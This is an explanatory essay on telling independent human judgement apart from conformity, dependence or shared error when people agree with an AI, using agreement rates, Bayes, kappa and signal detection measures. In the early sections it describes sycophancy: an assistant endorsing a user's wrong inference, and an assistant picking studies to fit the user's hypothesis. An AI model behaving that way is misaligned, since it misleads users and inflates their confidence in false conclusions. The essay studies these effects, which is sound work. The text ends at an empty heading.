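# How to tell whether people who agree with an AI system are judging for themselves

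## Five ways a person can come to agree with an AI system

When people decide something with an AI system's help, the agreement rate is the share of cases in which their final answer matches the system's recommendation. It is easy to compute from a record of both answers, but hard to interpret. A high rate could mean that people have learned to judge as well as the AI or that they have stopped judging and follow it, and the rate alone is not evidence for either. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, point out that a match with the AI does not show when people were right or how the advice influenced them. They excluded several studies from their review for measuring only such things as accuracy, agreement and switching.

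Suppose a trainee at a health-information service uses an AI assistant to check the claim that adults who do not exercise regularly perform better with a certain sports drink. The claim is adapted from an example in *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), a preprint that models what people retain from checking claims with AI. The evidence is one randomised trial, in which people who got the drink outperformed people who got a placebo. The assistant's verdict is "supported", and the trainee enters the same verdict.

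Whether they are right depends on who took part in the trial. If the participants were adults who do not exercise regularly, the trial supports the claim. If they were trained athletes, it does not show what happens in other people, and the right response is to withhold judgement. The service's log contains two matching entries but no record of who the participants were or whether the trial supports the claim.

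### Five histories behind the same entry

Perhaps the trainee read the trial first, confirmed that its participants were the people the claim is about, and would have entered "supported" without the assistant. This is *independent judgement*, an answer that a person reaches from the evidence and would have reached without knowing the AI's answer. A trainee who opens the trial after seeing the verdict, and finds what she expected, has looked at the evidence but might not have reached the same answer by herself. An independent judgement can still be wrong, because people can misread a trial on their own.

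Perhaps she was about to enter "insufficient evidence", but changed her answer when she saw the assistant's verdict and remembered that her supervisor reviews every entry that differs from it. *Conformity* is adopting an answer because of who gives it or who is watching, and not because of the reasons offered. *Deference* is similar, but the person adopts the answer because she believes the source is reliable. A trainee defers if she takes the assistant's word after comparing its last two hundred verdicts with those of senior reviewers and finding few misses. Nobody could tell from a single claim whether she was deferring or conforming. But her deference should weaken if she learns that the assistant does badly on sports nutrition, while conformity to the supervisor should weaken if she is promised that nobody will look at the entries.

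*Dependence* takes longer to develop. Suppose the trainee has run every claim through the assistant for a year and, without it, no longer thinks to ask who took part in a trial, or never learned to ask. She is dependent if she cannot do the task as well without the AI as she could before she used it, or as she could have after practising without it. Both comparisons differ from the drop in performance when someone takes the tool away. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, calls that drop the tool-removal cost and warns that it measures what the tool currently contributes, not lost skill or psychological dependence.

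Suppose the trainee judged 60% of claims correctly before she used the assistant, and now judges 90% correctly with it and 70% without it. Her score drops 20 points when she loses the assistant, but it is still 10 points higher than when she started. If colleagues who spent the same year practising by hand now score 80%, her unaided score is 10 points below what she would probably have reached by practising that way. She is dependent compared with her colleagues but not compared with her past self, so anyone who claims dependence has to say which comparison they mean.

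In another history the participants were trained athletes, and both the assistant and the trainee missed it. She had settled on her answer before she opened the assistant's verdict. This is a *shared error*, a mistake that the person and the AI both make without either influencing the other on that case. Observers can easily take it for conformity, especially when the mistake is tempting. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer, and had an assistant sometimes recommend that answer. People with no assistant got only 45.8% right, so some of those who matched the bad advice would presumably have made the same mistake alone. A trainee who makes a shared error has judged badly but, by the definition above, independently.

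The influence can also run from the person to the AI. The trainee typed that the trial looked solid and surely settled the matter, and the assistant agreed. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) defines it broadly as an AI system agreeing with users even when this is unwarranted, and notes that studies have measured it in different ways, from endorsing false facts to leaving a user's framing of a problem unchallenged. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) separates informational sycophancy, such as confirming that Sydney is the capital of Australia, from cognitive sycophancy, where the system goes along with a user's interpretation. If the trial was in athletes, the trainee met the cognitive form, because the assistant agreed with a wrong inference she had drawn from accurate facts.

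An assistant can do the same thing without a single false statement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) works out what happens when an AI picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis. Call the trainee's hypothesis h\*, and suppose she treats every study the assistant shows her as a fair draw from the literature. By Bayes' rule, each study d multiplies her odds on h\* against a rival hypothesis h′ by the ratio

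p(d | h\*) / p(d | h′).

If the assistant draws its studies from p(d | h\*), the distribution that would hold if she were right, instead of the true distribution, the logarithm of this ratio is positive on average whenever the two hypotheses predict different data. Her confidence therefore tends to rise whether or not h\* is true. Asking whether she checked the evidence would not help, because the bias comes from how the assistant chose the studies, and she may have read each one closely and reasoned correctly from it.

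These five ways do not cover every case. For example, the assistant might explain why the participants matter, and the trainee might go back to the trial, see the point and change her mind. Reasons would have persuaded her, so she would not be conforming, but she would not be judging independently either if she needed the assistant to raise the point.

### What each history predicts

An assessor can't rerun the trainee's morning, but can ask what would have happened if the AI had been wrong, had been absent, or had not known her opinion. The assessor can arrange these conditions by planting wrong advice, taking the tool away, or hiding the person's view from the AI.

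| How the match came about | If the AI had been wrong | If the AI had been absent | If the AI had not known the person's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judgement | The person keeps her answer and the two differ | Same answer | No change |
| Conformity | The person follows the AI into the mistake | Her own answer, which may differ | No change |
| Dependence | The person often fails to notice | Worse work than before, or than after practice without the AI | No change |
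| Shared error | It was wrong; had it been right, the two would have differed | Same mistake | No change |
| The AI adopted the person's view | It would usually be wrong because she was, so no disagreement shows | Same answer, perhaps with less confidence | The AI may answer differently |

The entries are tendencies, since a person who usually judges for herself will sometimes defer to the AI. Even if they always held, no single column would distinguish all five rows. Three trainees would give the same answer without the assistant: the one who judged the trial well, the one who shared the AI's mistake, and the one whose opinion the AI repeated. To tell good judgement from a shared mistake, an assessor needs a *reference answer*, which is an answer treated as correct and established without the AI under test. To find out whether the AI copied the trainee, the assessor has to hide the trainee's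 opinion from the AI.

Testing people with wrong advice from the AI doesn't distinguish between conformity, dependence and reasonable deference, since any of these can lead a person to accept it. A test without the AI then helps, because a trainee who merely conformed may still be able to do the work.

Asking the trainee whether she made up her own mind is a poor shortcut, because she could sincerely say yes in most of the cases in the table. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, set out conditions under which a person has handed the forming of a belief to an AI. One condition is that the AI's output helped cause the person to adopt the belief, rather than merely coinciding with it. They add that a person can meet this condition and still feel entirely autonomous, because the AI may have shaped which considerations seemed important to her.

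### One answer, a change over time, and a pattern across answers

The five ways differ in kind, so an assessor needs different amounts of evidence for each. Conformity describes one answer on one occasion. Dependence is a change in what a person can do, so an assessor has to compare people over time or between groups to find it. Shared error is a relation between the person's set of answers and the AI's. A single shared mistake may be chance, so an assessor needs many cases to learn whether the two tend to err on the same questions.

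Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, draw a similar distinction between overreliance and overdependence. They define overreliance as a failure in a particular instance, such as accepting a wrong output, and overdependence as a lasting pattern of substituting the AI's processing for one's own judgement and learning. They write that each can contribute to the other, but either can occur alone. A skilled reviewer in a hurry may accept one wrong verdict without losing any skill. Another reviewer may rely for years on an assistant that makes no errors, and then be unable to do the job when the assistant fails.

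Most people will come to agree with an AI system through a mixture of these ways. A trainee may defer to the assistant in her first months because she fears the supervisor. She therefore gets little practice, and by the end of the year she follows the assistant because she has no view of her own to give up. Or she may arrive with a hunch that the assistant endorses, and then hold it so firmly that a colleague's correction doesn't change her mind. There may then be no single answer to whether a person's agreement is conformity or dependence, even if there is one for a given claim on a given day.

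### Doing well with the AI and learning from it

Dependence is hard to see while the AI is present because people can do well at a task without learning it. In *Learning Versus Performance*, a review of decades of experiments, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define learning as relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that support long-term retention and transfer to new cases. They define performance as the temporary fluctuations seen during or right after practice. Either can change without the other. In a classic experiment they describe, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze daily for 17 days. Rats that got no food in the maze until day 11 made as many errors up to then as rats that never got any, then almost immediately improved to about the level of rats fed there from the start. They had been learning the maze even though their performance didn't show it. In some cases, the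 practice conditions that produce the most errors even produce the most learning.

With AI the worry is the reverse, that people perform well but learn little. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, studied a widely used mathematics platform and compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are much harder to hand over. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer on word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% in supervised tests and rose by 85% in unsupervised ones. The researchers never observed AI use directly, and the size of the supervised loss is very uncertain, with a confidence interval running from a 2% fall to a 44% fall. The opposite directions of the two changes are more informative, because an assessor with only the unsupervised scores would have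 concluded that students were getting better at word problems.

### Handing over a subtask and handing over the judgement

Giving work to a machine can still be reasonable. *Cognitive offloading* is psychologists' term for reducing mental effort by shifting part of a task onto an external aid, such as a written list or a calculator. Shaw and Nave contrast it with "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt the AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny and stop deliberating. Rismanchian and colleagues illustrate the difference with two students. One multiplies on a calculator but still has to work out which numbers to multiply and whether the result makes sense. The other skips both steps by pasting the whole problem into a chatbot and copying the solution. Our trainee would be offloading if she had the assistant list the trial's participants, dose and duration and then decided for herself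 what they implied, but surrendering if she just accepted the assistant's verdict.

The distinction is less clear than the two words suggest. *Surrender* is a mental process, so an answer that matches the AI's is consistent with it but doesn't prove it. Handing over a narrow subtask isn't always safe either. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) focuses on what the task was meant to build, and uses "answer offloading" for handing over the work a learner was supposed to practise. If trainees are learning to identify who took part in a trial, asking an AI to list the participants deprives them of that practice. An experienced reviewer loses much less by asking for the same list.

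Deference can also be sensible. Shaw and Nave themselves say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since following a statistically superior system may be the best policy available. If the assistant is right on 95% of such claims and the trainee on 80%, and she can't tell which of its verdicts are wrong, she will get more claims right by accepting them all than by going with her own view. She would understand little about any of the claims, but that doesn't matter if the service only needs correct entries this week.

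It becomes one if the service relies on her to catch the other 5%, or to do the work when the assistant is unavailable. *Agentivism* (2026), which proposes a theory of learning for people who work with AI, distinguishes learning from successful assistance by how people later perform with less support. Where independent judgement matters, Trattner recommends measuring both what the assistance contributes now and what using it changes later.

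## How much an agreement rate can tell you

An agreement rate combines how often a person accepts the AI's advice when it is right with how often she accepts it when it is wrong. An assessor would want to know each number separately, but many pairs of these numbers produce the same rate.

Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions and is right on 80% of them. Three reviewers see its answer to each question and enter either that answer or the opposite one. The first is a perfect judge, who accepts all of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The second is partly discerning and accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The third is indiscriminate and accepts 80% of each, perhaps because she rejects one answer in five at random to look diligent. Over 1,000 questions, each of them agrees with the AI 800 times.

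| Reviewer | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Agreement rate | Share of accepted advice that is right | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 800 of 800 | 0 of 200 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Partly discerning | 720 of 800 | 80 of 200 | 80% | 90% | 84% |
| Indiscriminate | 640 of 800 | 160 of 200 | 80% | 80% | 68% |

The three reviewers differ in *discernment*, which is how much more often a person accepts correct advice than incorrect advice. The gap between the two acceptance rates is 100 percentage points for the perfect judge, 50 for the partly discerning reviewer and zero for the indiscriminate one. Any given answer from the AI has an 80% chance of being right. That chance rises to 100% if the perfect judge accepts the answer and to 90% if the partly discerning reviewer does, but it stays at 80% if the indiscriminate reviewer does.

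She would also have done better to accept everything, which would have made 80% of her answers correct instead of 68%. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove more generally that in yes-or-no decisions, people who cannot tell right advice from wrong can't be expected to beat an AI that does better than chance. They also work out how much accuracy can vary at a fixed agreement rate. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people accept 70% of its advice, their final accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%, and it would average 58% if they couldn't tell right advice from wrong.

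With both figures at 80%, the range is 60% to 100%. A reviewer at 60% accepts all 200 wrong answers and 600 of the 800 right ones. An assessor should trust the advice slightly less when she agrees with it, because only 75% of the answers she accepts are right, compared with 80% of all the answers.

An extreme agreement rate is more informative if the assessor knows how accurate the AI was on the same questions. Someone who agrees 95% of the time with an AI that is right 80% of the time must have accepted wrong advice on at least 15% of the questions, or three quarters of the AI's mistakes. Someone who agrees with this AI less than 60% of the time must do worse than the AI alone, however well she chooses which answers to accept. The assessor can conclude much less from a rate between these extremes.

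### When agreement is evidence that the advice is right

The last step for the three reviewers is an application of Bayes' rule. An accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 that an answer is right. Learning that a reviewer accepted it multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio:

P(accepts | advice is right) / P(accepts | advice is wrong).

For the partly discerning reviewer, the ratio is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, so the odds become 9 to 1, a 90% chance that the advice is correct. For the indiscriminate reviewer, it is 0.8/0.8, or 1, so the odds don't change. The perfect judge never accepts wrong advice, so any advice she accepts is correct. In general, a person's agreement is evidence for the advice only to the extent that they are more likely to accept correct advice than wrong advice.

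The philosopher Alvin Goldman derived this rule for human experts in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He asks how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree, and whether it helps to count the other experts on each side. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand such followers add no evidence that the guru is right, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as he is.

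Write X(H) for the guru's belief in a hypothesis H, and Y(H) for a follower's belief in it. The likelihood ratio for the two beliefs together is the product of

P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not-H)

and

P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not-H).

The top ratio is the weight of the guru's opinion alone. The bottom ratio is what the follower adds, which is 1/1 for a blind follower. Goldman then shows that a follower who isn't blind can also add nothing. She might side with the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, but she adds nothing if she is as likely to do so when H is false as when it is true. He calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The indiscriminate reviewer is a non-discriminating reflector of an AI.

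Occasional disagreement with an AI system does not prove that a person is judging for themselves. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence* (2019), describes a student in a logic exam who rolls a die before each question. He copies his neighbour's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he enters the opposite. He will disagree with his neighbour about one time in six, and if she is good at logic, he will usually be right. But someone who has already seen her answers learns nothing from his except when he rolled a six.

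For Goldman, a person's agreement can count even if she didn't work alone, as long as she could have noticed a mistake if there had been one. She might reach her view by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or she might hear the other person's reasons and agree only after looking for objections and answering them. When one person has argued another into agreement, Barnett would ask how likely the second person was to be persuaded by a good argument, and how likely by a bad one. If an AI system is so fluent that it would have convinced a trainee whether its argument was good or bad, her agreement gives other people little evidence that it is right.

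Agreement can be strong evidence even when the agreement rate is low. Take a reviewer who works alone, is right on 80% of questions, and makes mistakes that are unrelated to the AI's. She gives the same answer as the AI on only 68% of questions: 64% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong. When their answers match, the answer has a 94% chance of being right. Her agreement is therefore much stronger evidence than that of the indiscriminate reviewer, who agrees with the AI more often.

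### Can a follower's agreement still carry weight?

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, disputes the view that dependent opinions are worthless. He argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese overview of the dispute, describe Coady's main example, in which people repeat a weather forecast. These people may be poor forecasters but good judges of forecasters. If they trust the forecaster because they know her record, a stranger who hears them repeat her forecast gains a reason to believe it.

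Jennifer Lackey, whose argument Barnett sets out and tests, makes the related objection that someone can depend on another person's answer and still use her own judgement, by double-checking the answer or by first checking that the source is reliable. Lackey agrees that merely parroting an answer adds nothing, but she thinks this is because someone who does so is irrational and therefore not the equal of the person he copies.

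Double-checking fits Goldman's rule. In one of Barnett's examples, the student who copies has a 50% chance of finding and correcting a mistake. If a reviewer does as well with the AI that is right 80% of the time, accepting all of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, her acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the chance that an answer is right from 80% to 89%. If she checks but never changes an answer, the ratio is 1, and her acceptance is no evidence that the answer is right.

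Vetting the source is harder to classify. Suppose a service uses one of two versions of an assistant, one right on 90% of questions and the other on 70%. An assessor thinks each version is equally likely to be in use, so he gives any answer an 80% chance of being right. A trainee has studied the record of the version in use. She never looks at the questions themselves, but would accept every answer from the better version and refuse to use the worse one. When the assessor sees her accept an answer, he can infer that the better version is in use and raise his estimate that the answer is right to 90%.

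So Coady is right that a follower who never examines a question can add evidence, but Goldman's likelihood-ratio rule already allows for this. Averaged over the two versions, the trainee accepts about 56% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. That gives a likelihood ratio of 2.25, the same as for the partly discerning reviewer, who does examine the questions.

The trainee also contributes limited evidence. Her second acceptance adds nothing to her first, and if the assessor already knows which version the service uses, even her first adds nothing. Barnett similarly says of the exam that if a student has vetted his neighbour and found her reliable, that is a reason to trust her answers even if he falls ill and never copies them. The evidence is his vetting, and copying her answers would only be a sign of it. The trainee has learned to judge the assistant but may still be unable to judge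 a single claim, which matters a lot to an assessor who wants to know what she has learned.

Barnett answers Lackey's remark about parrots with a case in which nobody is irrational and nobody copies. Millions of people sex chickens by the same method, which is right 90% of the time and which none of them misapplies. They all look at the same bird and say it is male. The chance that it is male is still 90%, the same as if only one person had looked. Barnett concludes that how much agreement tells us depends on whether an observer could have predicted it, and that influence is only one way agreement becomes predictable. People who learned from the same material as an AI system may agree with it predictably even if they never see its answers.

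### What a run of agreements shows about the person

An assessor of learning usually wants to know about the person rather than the advice. The same reasoning can be applied to how she reaches her answers. Suppose a trainee has agreed twenty times in a row with the AI that is right 80% of the time. If she copies the AI, such a run is certain. If she judges perfectly, she disagrees whenever the AI is wrong, so the probability of the run is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01. The run is therefore about 87 times as likely if she copies as if she judges perfectly. An assessor who initially thought that one trainee in ten copies and the rest judge perfectly should now put the chance that this one copies at about 91%.

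If an AI is right 99% of the time, a perfect judge has about a 0.82 probability of agreeing with it twenty times in a row. After twenty agreements, the same assessor would raise his estimate of the probability of copying from 10% to about 12%. He would need about 444 agreements in a row for evidence as strong as before. Agreement is less informative when the AI is more accurate, because good judges and copiers give the same answers on all but a few questions. Schoeffer and colleagues' formula implies the same about final accuracy. If the AI is right 99% of the time and people accept 99% of its advice, their final accuracy must be between 98% and 100%, whichever advice they reject. Raees and Papangelis similarly observe that people who accept everything from a highly accurate system will do well but are only complying.

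A longer record doesn't always help either. The three reviewers in the table each agree with 80% of the AI's answers. If the questions come in random order and the assessor has no reference answers, each reviewer is equally likely to produce any given sequence of matches and mismatches. Even a million entries would not help the assessor tell which reviewer produced them.

Changes in the rate are just as ambiguous. A trainee who starts out right on 60% of questions, with mistakes unrelated to the AI's, will match the AI 56% of the time. If she becomes a perfect judge, her agreement rate will rise to 80%. If she increasingly copies the AI instead, the rate will pass 80% as it rises to 100%. And if she copied from her first day and later became a perfect judge, the rate would fall from 100% to 80%.

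Schoeffer and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI that is right 70% of the time. Without explanations, people accept half of its advice and get half of the answers right. Adding either of two kinds of explanation raises their accuracy to 60%. With the first, people accept only 30% of the advice, all of it right. With the second, they accept 90%, and all the advice they reject is right. An assessor who took rising agreement as a sign of progress would prefer the second explanation, even though it led people to accept all of the AI's mistakes.

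### Correcting for chance

Researchers who compare two sets of answers often correct the agreement rate for chance. A common statistic for this is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. It deals with a real problem. If a trainee and an assistant each enter "supported" for 90% of claims and "not supported" for the rest, without reading any of them, they will still match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is

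κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is the rate at which two parties would match if each answered at random, with the same proportions of yes and no as in their real answers. For the pair who read nothing, kappa is 0. For two identical sets of answers that include both yes and no, it is 1.

Kappa does not distinguish between the three reviewers. Suppose "yes" is correct on half the questions, and neither the AI nor the reviewers treat the two answers differently. Everyone then says yes half the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 50%, and the perfect judge, the partly discerning reviewer and the indiscriminate one all have a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A copier has a kappa of 1, and the reviewer who works alone and is right 80% of the time has a kappa of 0.36. Ranking them by kappa would therefore put the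 copier first and the only reviewer who worked alone last.

Kappa's correction removes the matches expected from two parties who ignore the question and each other. It doesn't remove matches that come from copying, so kappa still counts those as agreement. An assessor could instead calculate kappa between each reviewer and the reference answers. That would give 1, 0.68 and 0.36 for the three reviewers in the table and rank them properly, but it would measure their accuracy, and the plain percentage of correct answers gives the same ranking.

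### Matching advice that the person never saw

With reference answers, an assessor can separate a person's agreement with the AI on questions it gets right from their agreement on questions it gets wrong. Suppose two people both match the AI on 90% of the questions it gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. These rates don't show that both were partly discerning in using its advice, because one of them may never have seen it.

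Some questions are harder than others, for people and AI systems alike. Someone who works alone might be right on 90% of the questions that the AI gets right, and make the same mistake as the AI on 40% of those it gets wrong. She has "accepted" 40% of the AI's wrong advice only in the sense that she made the same errors. Barnett gives an everyday cause of shared errors. When a teacher explains some topics clearly and others confusingly, students tend to miss the same problems without copying from each other.

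The other person does see the advice. On her own, she would answer 80% of questions correctly, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. When the AI contradicts her, she switches to its answer half the time if it is right and a quarter of the time if it is wrong. On questions the AI gets right, she would have matched it 80% of the time on her own, and switching adds 10 points. On questions it gets wrong, she would have matched it 20% of the time on her own, and switching adds 20 points. Her agreement rates are also 90% and 40%, but the AI caused half of her matches with its wrong answers.

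Both people's final answers are right on 84% of questions, and either person's agreement with the AI is equally good evidence that the AI is right. Those answers don't distinguish the two people, so to find out that the AI influenced only one of them, the assessor needs to know what each would have answered without its advice.

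## Comparing answers before and after correct and incorrect advice

The most direct way to learn what someone would have answered without the AI is to ask her before she sees its advice. In a two-stage test, the trainee reads a claim and its evidence, enters an answer and rates her confidence. She then sees the assistant's verdict, which is right on some claims and wrong on others, enters a final answer and rates her confidence again. Raees and Papangelis found a multi-step procedure of this kind in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

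The assessor needs a reference answer for every claim so that he knows which of the assistant's verdicts are wrong. Some may be the assistant's own mistakes. Others may be *planted errors*, wrong advice that he includes on purpose to see whether the trainee catches it. He also has to hide the trainee's first answer from the assistant, which might otherwise repeat it back to her.

### Which answers moved

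Suppose the trainee judges 100 claims as "supported" or "not supported", and the assistant is right on 80 of them. Before seeing its verdicts, she is right on 56 of those 80 and on 14 of the other 20, for a total of 70. After seeing them, she switches to the right answer on 18 of the 24 claims where only the assistant was right, and to the wrong answer on 7 of the 14 where only she was right. She changes nothing where the assistant agrees with her.

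| First answers | Claims | Switches to the assistant's answer | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| Assistant right, trainee wrong | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| Assistant wrong, trainee right | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 25 | 81 |

Her agreement rate rises from 62% to 87%, and her accuracy rises from 70% to 81%, one point higher than the assistant's accuracy alone. Of the 87 final answers that match the assistant's, 62 already matched before she saw any advice. She changed only 25 answers, 7 of them for the worse. Someone who saw only her final answers could wrongly conclude that the assistant had influenced all 87.

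The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. Here it is 25 of 38, or 66%. The denominator is worth checking in published figures. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) defines the switch fraction this way in its survey of earlier measures, but also uses the name for a measure that divides by all the recommendations, which would give 25% here.

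For numerical answers, researchers often use the *weight of advice*, which is how far the person moved as a share of the distance to the advice:

|final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|.

Suppose the trainee first puts the chance that a claim is true at 40%, the assistant puts it at 80%, and she moves to 50%. She has moved 10 of the 40 points between their estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.25. With yes-or-no answers, the weight can only be 0 or 1 when she and the assistant disagree, so its average is the switch fraction. Recording confidence as a probability lets the assessor see when advice changed her confidence but not her answer.

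Unlike the two measures above, the two that Schemmer and colleagues (2023) use show whether the moves were improvements. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first answers that the person corrects when the AI gives right advice, and *relative self-reliance* is the share of right first answers that she keeps when the AI gives wrong advice. The trainee scores 75% (18/24) on the first and 50% (7/14) on the second. Both numbers are necessary because someone who accepts every verdict scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while someone who ignores the assistant scores the reverse.

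Even with 100 claims, these percentages are imprecise. The 50% is based on 14 claims and has a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 73%. The interval for the 75% is about 55% to 88%. An assessor could not yet rule out that she accepts useful and harmful corrections equally often. Comparing people is even harder, because each person's rates depend on which claims she first got right or wrong. A strong reviewer makes few initial mistakes for the AI to correct, and those are probably on the hardest claims, so she may accept a smaller share of the useful corrections than a beginner would.

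### Discernment and response tendency

A person might keep half of her right answers because she can't tell when the assistant is wrong, or because she tends to accept whatever it recommends. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise, separates discernment, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, from *response tendency*, a general leaning towards accepting or rejecting advice regardless of the evidence. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to cases where a person's own answer differs from the AI's.

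Imagine that each piece of contradictory advice strikes the trainee as more or less convincing. Right advice is more convincing on average, but some wrong advice is convincing too. She accepts any advice that passes a certain threshold. Her discernment is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong advice make on her, and her response tendency is where she sets the threshold. Call the rate at which she accepts right advice the hit rate H, and the rate at which she accepts wrong advice the false-alarm rate F. If both kinds of impression follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

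d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means that she cannot tell right advice from wrong. A negative c means that she leans towards accepting advice, and a positive c that she leans towards rejecting it.

The trainee has H = 75% and F = 50%, so her d′ is 0.67 and her c is −0.34. The table compares her with two colleagues who gave the same first answers.

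| | Useful corrections taken | Right first answers kept | Final agreement | Final accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | 75% | 50% | 87% | 81% | 0.67 | −0.34 |
| Undiscerning colleague | 67% | 36% | 87% | 77% | 0.06 | −0.40 |
| Wary colleague | 50% | 75% | 77.5% | 78.5% | 0.67 | +0.34 |

The undiscerning colleague has the same agreement rate and switch fraction as the trainee, but she can barely tell good advice from bad. The wary colleague can tell good advice from bad as well as the trainee can, but agrees with the assistant much less often. Ranking the three by agreement would therefore mostly reflect how readily each accepts advice, whether it is good or bad.

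Separating the two also shows what kind of training might help. Berger and colleagues write final accuracy as

p_H · p_AI + p_H (1 − p_AI)(1 − F) + (1 − p_H) p_AI · H,

where p_H and p_AI are the accuracies of the person and the AI, and the errors of the two are unrelated. For the trainee this is 0.56 + 0.07 + 0.18 = 0.81. If she kept her discernment but set the best possible threshold, she would reach only about 81.4%. Telling her to trust the assistant more, or less, would achieve almost nothing. She needs to get better at telling when it is wrong.

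In Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, which ranged from skin-cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection, people took right advice that contradicted them in only 34% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80%. Those averages imply a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63. These people were worse than the trainee at telling right advice from wrong, and they leaned strongly towards keeping their own answers even though the AI was usually more accurate than they were. In small tests, it may be impossible to calculate either measure directly. If someone keeps all 14 of her right answers, F is zero and z(F) is infinite, so the assessor has to adjust the rates or collect more cases.

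### Similar agreement, different influence

Campagner and colleagues compared four diagnostic studies in which clinicians judged a case, saw an AI system's advice and then judged again. They report 330 clinicians, although the samples they describe add up to 314. Their *influence index* is the change in the clinicians' chance-corrected agreement with the AI from their first answers to their final ones.

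| Study | Final agreement with the AI | Answers that switched to the AI's, as a share of all answers | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 81% | 7% | 0.13 |
| ECG | 79% | 10% | 0.18 |
| X-ray | 72% | 19% | 0.27 |
| MRI | 71% | 3% | 0.00 |

The X-ray and MRI readers agreed with the AI about equally often, but the X-ray readers switched to its answer roughly six times as often as the MRI readers did. When the MRI readers agreed with the AI, they had usually reached the same answer on their own. The MRI readers also rejected useful corrections more often than they took them, while the X-ray readers did the opposite.

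The X-ray figures come from seven orthopaedists reading 12 images each, so they could easily be quite inaccurate. The MRI study had 12 radiologists and 120 scans. Its influence index of zero is hard to reconcile with the values for its subgroups, which range from 0.03 to 0.18, but the low rate of switching also suggests that the advice had little influence, and that rate doesn't depend on a correction for chance.

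The MRI readers changed about 6% of their answers after seeing the AI's advice, and only about half of those changes were towards the AI's answer. People sometimes change their minds when they look at a scan a second time. To know how many changes the advice caused, an assessor needs a comparison group that gets a second look without any advice.

### When nobody recorded a first answer

Some experiments offer the advice straight away and use people without an AI as the baseline. In the first of Shaw and Nave's three experiments, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, and 238 had a chat assistant that they could consult or ignore. The researchers randomly set the assistant to be right or wrong on each puzzle. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the assistant got 71.0% right when it was set to be right, about 25 percentage points higher, and 31.5% when it was set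 to be wrong, about 14 points lower. These averages include the puzzles on which people never opened the chat, nearly half of the total.

When people opened the chat, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and incorrect advice 79.8% of the time. Berger and colleagues found that people resist advice, but part of the difference comes from what the two teams counted. Berger and colleagues counted only advice that contradicted an answer the person already had. Shaw and Nave's rates also include people who would have reached the AI's answer anyway, and people who had no answer yet and opened the chat to get one. Without people's first answers, we can't tell how many were in each group.

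A control group can correct for this on average. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues asked 47 trained tutors and 48 crowd workers to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Each person judged 20 items without AI and 20 in each of several conditions with AI advice, which was right 80% of the time. When people saw only the AI's label, tutors made the same error as the AI on 66% of the items it got wrong, and crowd workers on 76%. The researchers count all of these errors as over-reliance. But without advice, the two groups erred on 52% and 54% of such items, so the label added only about 14 points for the tutors and 22 for the crowd workers.

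Chen and colleagues conclude that novices (crowd workers) follow the AI too readily when it is wrong, while experts (tutors) ignore it too often when it is right. The difference looks simpler in a signal detection analysis. With the label alone, tutors accepted 79% of right advice and 66% of wrong advice, and crowd workers accepted 87% and 76%. These averages give both groups almost the same d′, about 0.4, but a c of about −0.6 for the tutors and −0.9 for the crowd workers. So the crowd workers were more willing to accept advice but about as good at judging it. They ended up slightly more accurate because the AI was usually right. Without AI, the tutors scored 70% and the crowd workers 71%, so the tutors showed no greater skill at the task, and the study provides little evidence about how real experts treat advice.

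Written explanations also made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not significantly improve accuracy.

### An average effect of zero

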